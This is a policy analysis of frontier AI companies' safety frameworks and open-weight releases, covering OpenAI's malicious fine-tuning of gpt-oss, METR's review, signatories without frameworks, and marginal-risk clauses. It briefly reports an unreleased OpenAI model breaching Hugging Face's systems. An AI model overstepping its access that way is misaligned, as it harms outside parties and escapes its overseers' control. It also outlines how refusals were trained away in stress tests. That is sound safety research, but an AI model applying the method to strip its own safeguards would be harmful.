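### How much the frameworks commit companies to

The study by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, gives a less favourable picture than METR's list of elements. It gave each framework an overall score based on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

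These scores are low, but the benchmark is demanding, and the other industries had decades to develop their practices. It is more useful to compare the scores with what AI companies already do. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of risk management | Median | With every best existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
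| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the widest gap, and a company could close much of it by copying its competitors. There is less to copy in risk analysis, where every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Vague limits are a bigger problem for an open-weight developer because it cannot correct a mistake after release.

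The overall scores are little help in judging how companies handle open weights. None of the study's four headings covers the form of release. The risk treatment heading includes protection against theft and measures such as filters and usage monitoring, so a company can earn credit for safeguards that would not protect a downloaded model. Anthropic, which publishes no weights, came first and Cohere, which publishes the weights of its best models, came last, but two companies are too few to show a pattern.

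The study also graded the companies' written frameworks, not what the companies did. Its scores apply to the 2025 versions, before Meta replaced its framework and OpenAI added a second one.

### Rules for weights that are supposed to stay secret

METR describes weight security as measures to prevent "model weight access by unauthorized actors". Companies typically promise stronger protection as their models become more capable, so that the most dangerous weights would be safe even from sophisticated attackers.

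Suppose a framework requires a company to secure a model's weights against organised criminals once the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Publishing the weights seems to defeat the purpose of this rule, since it would give criminals access to them. Read literally, however, the rule forbids only unauthorised access, so a company that authorised everyone to download the model would not break it.

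OpenAI's documents support both readings. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse, for a model with "High" biological capability. Releasing weights that need such strong protection would make little sense. But OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the relevant security measures under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights", so they stop applying once OpenAI releases the weights. The Seoul text has the same limitation.

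The literal reading is the safer guide to what the companies have promised. A security rule specifies how to guard the weights while the company decides what to do with them, and the deployment rules govern that decision. Security rules are still useful evidence of what a company believes, because a company that has written that the theft of a model's weights would be dangerous will have trouble arguing that publishing them is safe.

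### OpenAI's legal framework does not mention open weights

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets Californian and European rules. The document never mentions open weights. Its closest statement is that OpenAI considers "the model's release and distribution strategy" when choosing mitigations. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but this rule covers deployment in general.

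Parts of the document are poorly suited to open release. OpenAI writes that the risk of harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election, may be easier to address by monitoring use after release than by testing the model beforehand. This is reasonable for ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not monitor the use of a downloadable model, and it would have done little testing for this risk beforehand.

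The omission matters because this framework has some legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* is still in use and has clearer rules on open weights, but OpenAI did not write it to satisfy these laws.

The newer framework might not apply to a model like gpt-oss, because it covers only models that Californian and European law define as frontier or systemic-risk models, mainly by the amount of computation used in training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, so training used at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴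 operations. European law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. This estimate is rough, and European regulators can also designate a model below the threshold, but the framework probably would not cover an open model of that size.

### OpenAI's extra tests for open release

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model has High biological capability if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so a new model does not look less dangerous because other capable models have come out since then.

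OpenAI's tests are meant to show the most an attacker could get out of a model, so if OpenAI plans to publish the weights, its testers should fine-tune the model, as an attacker could. Releasing an existing model's weights can also trigger a new assessment, because it changes the conditions on which the earlier one was based. Meta adopted similar fine-tuning tests a year later.

OpenAI's thresholds are the same for open and closed models, and none explicitly forbids open release, but reaching the High threshold comes close to ruling it out in practice. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a High model, and it lists three ways to stop malicious users: the model reliably refuses to help them, OpenAI catches them by monitoring use, or only trusted people get access. None of these would work for long once anyone could download and retrain the model.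 In such a case, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, can propose a different form of deployment, most obviously keeping the model closed.

OpenAI's releases in the summer of 2025 followed this pattern. In July it launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed system that it treated as High in biology. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b after concluding that even a retrained copy did not reach the High threshold.

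### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests behind that conclusion. The OpenAI researchers made the model as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning, and measured the result. Developers had usually tested whether an open model, as released, refused harmful requests.

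OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one of the same quality from scratch. It then played this attacker, using its own best training methods to retrain gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI research because gpt-oss was far from the threshold there and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

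The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, while its general ability stayed about the same. They then trained one copy on biological problems, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

OpenAI compared the results with its own closed model, o3, which it had already judged to be below High in both areas. If the retrained gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below High too. To estimate the marginal risk of releasing the weights, OpenAI also compared the results with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from companies outside the Seoul commitments.

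| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 (closed) | One point better on one of four internal tests, worse on the others | Below o3 on every test where scores differed |
| Open models | Generally the best, though often by little | Not compared |
| Human experts | Better on long written questions, worse at troubleshooting laboratory work | No human results |

In biology, retraining made a large difference, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. It became very good at answering written questions but remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

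Retraining helped much less with hacking. On professional-level exercises, the retrained model scored three points below o3. In a harder test, no model completed a whole attack on a simulated network without help. The researchers estimated that the retrained model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed could not.

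The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work on its own, so a modest amount of extra training did not fix them. A later model with better general abilities could overcome them without special training in hacking.

Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological sources. The researchers found that gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar closed model trained without that reduction. This suggests that removing some of the data is not enough, though more thorough filtering did make a model harder to retrain in the experiment cited in the Singapore Consensus.

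The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also found that publishing it would add little to the biological capabilities already available in open models. This second finding depended on two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, that came out while the tests were under way. OpenAI's main open comparison had initially been DeepSeek's model, which the retrained gpt-oss generally outperformed. OpenAI could say that open models had reached a similar level only once it included the two newer models.

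The comparison probably overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not retrain the other open models or give them the same tools, and their worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss seem safer than it was. The training sets were small, the software tools around the model were fairly simple, and OpenAI did not try a second round of the large-scale training that gives a model most of its knowledge. Most of the tests also used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

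Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone, for the same reason as the international report: a series of small steps could take open models to High or Critical levels. They expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI's method could detect such a model but not make it safe to publish, and Wallace and colleagues expect that developers will need new ways to keep releases safe.

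### What the outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. According to OpenAI, the reviewers made 22 recommendations and it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. As a result, it added training data on laboratory errors and a new laboratory test whose answers were not online.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

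| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| Let the model make several attempts and choose the best one, in all evaluations | It had tried this in part and expected little improvement |
| Drop ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, from its criteria | The test covered a danger that the others missed |
| Measure how much an open model adds when closed models refuse to answer | Closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would reveal little |

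The third rejection is the least satisfying. An attacker might use a closed model for most of the work and an open one only for requests the closed model refuses. OpenAI explained why its existing tests could not measure this, but it did not show that the danger is small.

METR (2025) published its own account that October. METR had made seventeen of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and it concluded that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones. The exception was a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it bases this judgement on all the evidence together, and later added that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share them or explain how it chose them.

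This gap matters because the result may have depended heavily on one test. METR points out that o3, a model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biological evaluations, falling short only on ProtocolQA. The retrained gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on ProtocolQA, but without the criteria nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether passing it would have put the model over the High threshold, or how close the model came.

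The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI did not ask about attackers with more resources than it had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model at great expense for legitimate work and then publishes the improved version, which anyone could misuse. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its account. It says it made one material edit at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

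Despite these weaknesses, OpenAI's assessment is a better basis for releasing weights than a test of refusals. It addressed what others could do with the model and gave outsiders enough detail to criticise it. But under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of testing gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because methods for drawing out its abilities keep improving.

### Amazon's framework and Ergo

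Amazon's Ergo is a more demanding case than gpt-oss because it is probably Amazon's strongest model, and it came out sixteen months later, when open models were far more capable.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* focuses on severe risks unique to frontier models. METR's comparison lists three risk areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and automated AI research. When a model crosses a "critical capability threshold" in one of these areas, the developers must add appropriate safeguards. In its submission to the OECD-run *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon says it adds these safeguards before deploying the model.

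That submission discusses Amazon's Nova models, and Ergo does not carry the Nova name, but Amazon would find it hard to argue that the framework does not cover Ergo. The wording that METR quotes from the framework applies to any "Amazon frontier model", and Amazon introduced Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model".

Amazon published an assessment of Nova Premier under the framework in 2025. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) covers a newer model. Amazon kept the weights of both models private.

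A comparable assessment of Ergo would also have to cover what the model could do after other people retrained it. Amazon's own rules would allow it to publish the weights if a copy retrained for weapons or hacking stayed below all three thresholds. If the copy crossed one, Amazon would need safeguards that still work after publication. It is not established whether Amazon ran such tests before the release. Its announcement discusses coding, scientific and office tasks, speed and cost at length, but high scores on those tasks do not show that a model is safe to publish. The weights are on Hugging Face under a licence that Amazon wrote, but no licence can stop a person from retraining the model in private.

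OpenAI's results for gpt-oss offer little reassurance about Ergo, particularly on hacking. Gpt-oss failed mostly because it was bad at long tasks and at using its tools. Amazon built Ergo for long tasks and says it can plan, check its own work and finish without human help. Ergo scored 46.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public coding benchmark, compared with 20.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.1 for GPT-5.5, both closed models of the previous generation. The benchmark does not test hacking, and Ergo may lack the specialised knowledge an attacker needs. But an attacker who retrained Ergo would start with a model much better at the general skills that gpt-oss lacked.

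## Which signatories published no framework, and what did they release meanwhile?

Amazon had published a framework when it released Ergo, so anyone can ask whether the company followed it. Six signatories had published no framework by late 2025, ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Zhipu. All but Inflection release model weights.

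Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax published the weights of new flagship models after missing the deadline. The six signatories that published no framework did not comply with the commitments. It is harder to say why they published none when twelve others did.

### The count

In December 2025, METR's list of signatories showed that twelve of the twenty had a framework and the six companies above had none. It treated IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on phones and other hardware people own. Neither document meets the pledge, which in AGORA's copy asks for "a safety framework focused on severe risks". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* uses the same list but counts eight failures because it includes IBM and Samsung.

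| Signatory | What it had published | Latest check | Weights released by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | No framework | June 2026 | Strongest model |
| Zhipu AI | No framework | June 2026 | Strongest model |
| MiniMax | No framework | December 2025 | Strongest model |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No framework | December 2025 | Strongest model |
| 01.AI | No framework | December 2025 | Weaker models only |
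| Inflection AI | No framework | December 2025 | None |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | December 2025 | Strongest model |
| Samsung Electronics | Framework for on-device AI | December 2025 | None |

The evidence is most recent for Mistral and Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, recorded that both had signed the pledge and published no framework. METR's check of the other six was a year old by December 2026, so any of them may have published a framework since. *Frontier Safety Policies* said in June 2026 that none of the three Chinese signatories had a framework, but it based this partly on METR's list.

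The deadline for publishing a framework was 10 February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) counted twelve frameworks that May in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, and METR also counted twelve in December. Apparently no company that lacked a framework in May had published one by December.

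METR checks only whether a suitable document exists. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen signatories in February 2025 and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. The ten included Mistral and Meta, although Meta had published its framework a week before the deadline.

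Homewood and colleagues propose that independent reviewers check whether companies follow their own frameworks, and they note that Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission such reviews. Mistral and MiniMax could not have been reviewed this way, because they had no framework to compare their conduct with.

### New flagships after the deadline

Mistral, Zhipu and MiniMax all released weights regularly after February 2025. The table gives their main releases and leaves out many smaller ones.

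| Company | Main open-weight releases after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI | Mistral Small 3.1 (March 2025), Mistral Large 3 (December 2025), Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-4.6 (September 2025), GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 (June 2025), MiniMax-M2 (October 2025), MiniMax M3 (2026) |

Mistral's published list of its key dates, which runs to April 2026, includes a July 2025 study of AI's environmental impact but no safety framework. The list is incomplete, since it omits Mistral Large 3, but it gives some idea of what the company chooses to publicize.

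The index's reviewers found very little published safety testing for the flagship models they examined, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3. Their developers, Zhipu and Mistral, both received an F for risk assessment. That grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard testers tried to elicit them, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, and outside testing before release. The Future of Life Institute said the two companies were among those that offered "little to no substance to assess".

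GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 came out after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, so the F grades apply to the models they replaced. It is not established what testing the newer models went through. The index does not cover MiniMax.

*Frontier Safety Policies* describes a November 2025 report by CAICT, the Chinese government-affiliated institute that followed up on the Chinese pledge. CAICT evaluated fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and judged two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model.

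If Zhipu published a safety framework, the public would know how it responds to a finding like that. OpenAI named the threshold that would have stopped the release of gpt-oss, so critics could argue about the evidence. If Mistral still had no framework in October 2026, nobody outside the company could know what test result, if any, would have kept the weights of Large 4 private.

### How Mistral and Zhipu scored

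The Future of Life Institute grades companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Its seven reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within an area, and the institute averages their grades. Meta is a useful comparison because it also releases model weights but has a framework.

| Area | Mistral | Zhipu | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | D+ |
| Current harms | F | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | C- |
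| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D | D+ |
| Overall, out of 4.3 | F (0.33) | D- (0.88) | D+ (1.32) |

Zhipu did better than Meta on current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks, privacy and real incidents. A framework evidently doesn't guarantee that a company's products do less harm, and a company without one can still train a model to behave reasonably well. Mistral also did badly on the benchmarks.

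Zhipu got a grade above an F for its framework even though it did not have one. The reviewers gave it a little credit for having a dedicated safety team and some for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

Mistral's score is an imperfect measure of its safety practices. The institute campaigns against developing superintelligence, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Another is how openly a company's leaders discuss catastrophic risk. A company that considers these fears exaggerated will lose marks for its opinions as well as its practices. Mistral also did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had only public information and could not tell whether the company lacked a safety practice or had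 not disclosed it. None of this affects the finding that Mistral signed the pledge and published no framework.

Mistral received little bad publicity for breaking the pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) mentioned Mistral's failing grade but focused mainly on large companies that had weakened their earlier commitments. Mistral avoided that criticism because it had published no framework to weaken.

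### Zhipu's account of its own practice

Zhipu answered the survey question about the state of its safety framework by choosing "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The "yet" was part of the option's wording, so it doesn't amount to a promise to publish one.

Its other answers describe a company that does some safety work without publishing much of it:

| Subject | Zhipu's answer |
|---|---|
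| Safety staff | A "Safety Center" with more than ten full-time technical staff |
| The team's work | Preventing jailbreaks, building safety classifiers and controlling the online service |
| Independent testing before release | None commissioned for its most capable model |
| Version tested | The same version it released |
| Emergencies | A written plan, a live drill within the past year and contacts with government agencies |
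| Withdrawing a model | Can return to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this |
| Plan for keeping very advanced AI under control | Exists internally but is unpublished |

The institute could not verify these answers, though its reviewers credited Zhipu with some meaningful preparation for incidents. If the answers are accurate, Zhipu is better prepared for an emergency than its overall grade suggests.

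Most of this preparation applies only to Zhipu's own service, not to downloaded copies of GLM-5. Tests before release matter much more for a company that publishes its best model, and Zhipu had commissioned no independent help with them.

Zhipu said in the survey that it kept its plan for very advanced AI private because the field is developing rapidly and many uncertainties remain about the solutions. The question was about a different document, but this answer is the closest Zhipu came in the survey to explaining its missing framework. It is a weak excuse, because the twelve companies that published faced the same uncertainty and the Seoul text lets companies revise their approach as the science develops.

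Zhipu has since moved closer to compliance. Later in 2026 it published the risk management framework for open-weight models it wrote with Concordia AI. If that document counts, thirteen signatories have a framework. But it doesn't settle the thresholds for open-weight models, which Zhipu most needed to decide because its flagships are open-weight. The stricter count therefore remains twelve, and Zhipu is the closest of the six to joining them.

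### The quieter cases

The index did not ask the other four companies about their missing frameworks, and METR's list gives no reasons.

MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge three days before the deadline for publishing a framework, so they could hardly have met it. But METR still listed both as having no published framework at the end of 2025, when joining late was no longer an excuse. Nvidia and Magic joined at the same time and did publish frameworks.

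01.AI published no framework. By the time it signed a pledge about the most advanced models, it had largely given up training very large ones and was building business products on other companies' models. Its main open family, Yi-1.5, dates from May 2024. A framework would have applied to little of what it did, which makes the omission less serious but also makes it unclear why the company signed.

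TII kept publishing its Falcon models, including the Falcon-H1 family in May 2025. The largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models. Inflection has released no weights. The governments' announcement made no exception for companies without a frontier model, though both companies could argue that they have none and so have nothing to report.

MiniMax cannot make that argument, because it has published large models throughout the period. It deserves more scrutiny than it has received, because the index that drew attention to Mistral and Zhipu leaves it out.

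### Why these six?

Open release does not seem to explain the missing frameworks, because companies without one release weights at the same rate as companies with one (five of six and ten of twelve). The table leaves out IBM and Samsung because their documents fit neither group.

| Characteristic | With a framework (12) | Without one (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Releases some weights, late 2026 | 10 | 5 |
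| Releases its strongest model, late 2026 | 4 | 4 |
| Released its strongest model, May 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| Headquarters outside the United States | 3 | 5 |

By late 2026, four of the six companies without a framework were releasing their strongest model, compared with four of the twelve that had one. This difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 18,564 ways to pick six companies out of eighteen, 3,738 include at least four of the eight that release their strongest model, so a random draw would do so about one time in five. When the first companies signed in May 2024, the difference was slightly in the other direction.

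The explanation is still plausible, because a threshold could one day force such a company to withhold its main product. But Amazon, Cohere, G42 and Nvidia were in the same position and published frameworks anyway. Cohere's and Nvidia's include no condition for halting deployment, and Mistral could have written an equally undemanding one if it feared restricting its own releases.

Location fits the pattern better. Five of the six have their headquarters outside the United States, compared with three of the twelve. By the same calculation, a random draw would produce this about 3% of the time. But anyone who tests several explanations on the same eighteen companies has a good chance of finding one that looks convincing by luck.

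Differences in regulation do not fully explain it either. American law cannot have made the twelve publish, since California's law requiring frameworks took effect in January 2026 and all twelve had apparently published by May 2025. Chinese companies may have thought that satisfying their own regulators, who require a security assessment before launch, was enough. The index's reviewers suspected this of Zhipu and called its deference to government "complete passivity". But Mistral works under European rules and has signed the European Union's code of practice. G42 and TII are both in Abu Dhabi, yet G42 published a framework and promised an outside review of its compliance.

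Company size explains less than one might expect about which signatories published a framework. Homewood and colleagues point out that compliance reviews have some fixed costs, which may make them too expensive for a small company, but writing a framework is much cheaper. METR has published example drafts, including one for developers that have not reached the frontier, and offers to help companies write their own. Magic, a small start-up, published a framework, while IBM and Samsung, two of the largest signatories, did not. Mistral hired its hundredth employee in September 2024 and closed another large funding round a year later, so any shortage of staff or money should have been temporary.

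Distance from the frontier is a reasonable explanation for why 01.AI, TII and Inflection published no framework. It doesn't explain why Zhipu published none, since its GLM-5.3 led the open-weight models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. It also doesn't explain why Naver and G42 did publish frameworks, since neither had a model near the frontier.

Leaders' views on extreme risks do not reliably explain which companies published a framework by the deadline. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about such risks are often "distraction tactics", and has questioned the evidence that language models could help people make biological weapons. Someone with those views has little reason to write thresholds for these risks. But Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was the only chief executive among the nine companies in the index to sign the statement calling for a ban on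 superintelligence, and his company published no framework before the deadline. Meta, whose leaders had been among the industry's loudest sceptics of existential risk, published one on time.

Each explanation fits some companies but not others, and twenty signatories are too few to separate the causes. Location and open release are especially hard to tell apart. Of the six signatories that published no framework, the five outside the United States all release weights, and the sixth, Inflection, is American and closed. A good test would compare closed developers outside the United States with open ones in the same countries, but by late 2026 Samsung was the only signatory outside the United States that released no weights.

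## Did releases by outsiders loosen the signatories' own limits?

Developers that did not sign the Seoul commitments can still affect what a signatory may release, because some safety frameworks take competitors' behavior into account. Some frameworks measure a model's danger against what is already available, so each new open model makes the next one look less dangerous. Some also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor's are weaker.

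There is little evidence that outsiders' releases have led a signatory to publish weights. OpenAI cited outsiders' models as a supporting reason for releasing gpt-oss, and Meta and Amazon have promoted their open models as American competition for foreign ones. But no signatory has publicly said it relaxed a safety limit to publish a model.

### How a competitor's release changes a test result

Marginal risk is the risk in a world with the new release minus the risk in a world without it. The company's own model affects only the first figure, so when an outsider publishes a comparable model and raises the second, the difference shrinks.

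Suppose a signatory tests how often novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. Its framework forbids releasing a model that raises their success rate more than 15 percentage points above what they achieve with the best tools already available. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Success with the best available tools | Success with the signatory's model | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
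| March: the signatory tests its model | 20% | 45% | 25 points | Withhold |
| June: an outsider publishes a similar model | 40% | 45% | Not yet retested | Still withheld |
| July: the signatory repeats the test | 40% | 45% | 5 points | May release |

The signatory's model is the same in July as in March, and novices who use it succeed just as often. It passes in July only because the comparison group has a better tool.

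Meta's first framework came closest to this rule, through its "net new" and "uniquely enable" tests. Three companies now use fixed baselines for at least some of their thresholds. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons with that of the tools available in 2021, and Meta compares possible catastrophes with a world without general-purpose AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at a model that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, the July test in the example would still show a difference of 25 points, so the signatory would have to keep withholding the model.

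OpenAI uses a fixed baseline to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, but its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when deciding whether a dangerous model's safeguards are sufficient. The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. An outsider's release can therefore make weaker safeguards look adequate for an OpenAI model that is still above the threshold.

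### Should a company count what is already available?

The main argument for marginal-risk reasoning is that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can download an equally good one. In December 2026, for example, attackers could have used Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro even if every signatory had withheld its own weights, while ordinary users would have lost the benefits of the withheld models.

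More than 200 supporters of open models signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), which argues that people defending computer systems need models comparable to those the attackers use. Nine of the companies that signed it had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

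The companies acknowledge in the letter that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose "premature restrictions on open models" and favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The letter is about government policy, so it does not change any company's framework. Still, waiting for demonstrated harm is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, under which companies set their thresholds in advance.

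The marginal-risk argument also depends on the earlier model being a real substitute for the new one. A closed model isn't, because its developer can monitor users and close accounts. An open model may not be either, if it is too large for most attackers to run or improves less when they retrain it.

The main objection is that many small steps can add up to a large risk, as Bengio and colleagues and OpenAI's researchers have warned. In the example, the signatory publishes its model in July, and the success rate anyone can achieve rises to 45%. Three other companies then publish models that each add 12 points, raising the rate to 57%, 69% and finally 81%. Each release passes the 15-point test, so no company has broken its rule, but novices' success has risen 61 points from the original 20%, about four times the limit.

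The rule also gives the least cautious developer the most influence, since it publishes first and others can then follow. That developer may be a signatory. Mistral and Zhipu signed the pledge and released flagship models without having published a framework, and those models raise the baseline just as DeepSeek's do.

Marginal risk is a reasonable consideration when a company is deciding whether to release one model and a good substitute is already public. It works poorly as a permanent rule because it never sets a point at which the industry should stop. A fixed baseline sets one, but a company that follows it may have to withhold a model while competitors release an equivalent one. Many companies would find that hard to accept for long, which helps explain why some wrote exceptions into their frameworks.

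### What the companies said about less careful competitors

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written that the value of their restraint depends partly on what other developers do. Some of them can change their limits more than others under these statements.

| Company | Date | Wording | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4 February 2025 | One company's security is worth less "if not broadly applied across the field" | Security is a collective-action problem |
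| OpenAI | April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements" | A competitor's unsafe release raises the risk whatever OpenAI does |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2026; wording from the July 2026 version | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | A company that pauses alone may leave the field to less careful developers |

Google DeepMind's (2025) statement was about protecting weights from theft. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief will go after the least protected one, so a single company's security does little for society. It does even less if an outsider publishes equivalent weights, because nobody then needs to steal Google's. Google presented this as a reason for all developers to adopt stronger security together. The statement does not lower any standard, and in the same announcement Google described a more rigorous process for preventing misuse of its most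 capable models. But its reasoning about theft could also justify spending less on security when other companies spend little.

OpenAI's clause is more explicit. The company announced it in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and the full version appears in the framework under the heading "Marginal risk". It applies if another developer develops or releases a model with dangerous capabilities and does not use comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then reduce its own safeguards in that area only if it meets three conditions:

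- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is easy to meet if the other developer has published weights, because even a poorly protected closed service has more safeguards than a downloaded model. The first condition is harder to meet in principle, but it is also a test of marginal risk, and an outsider's open model makes almost any later release look like a small addition to the risk.

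The clause is not limited to closed models. To publish the weights of a dangerous model under it, OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering its requirements and show that its release was more protective than the outsider's, perhaps because it had removed dangerous material from the training data. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared and included a response from Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

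OpenAI may revise or drop the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the "critical" thresholds. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and the company had determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment, kept its largest planned training run on hold and added stronger monitoring. It was tightening its safeguards even though capable open models from outsiders were widely available by then. These measures covered its own development work, so they are only indirect evidence of how it would treat an open release.

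### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic made the largest change. In its original policy, from September 2023, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what others do from a stricter set it recommends for the whole industry.

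Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Second, governments had been slow to regulate and had become more interested in competitiveness. Third, some safeguards it expected to need for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

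The policy itself puts more weight on competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive who told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

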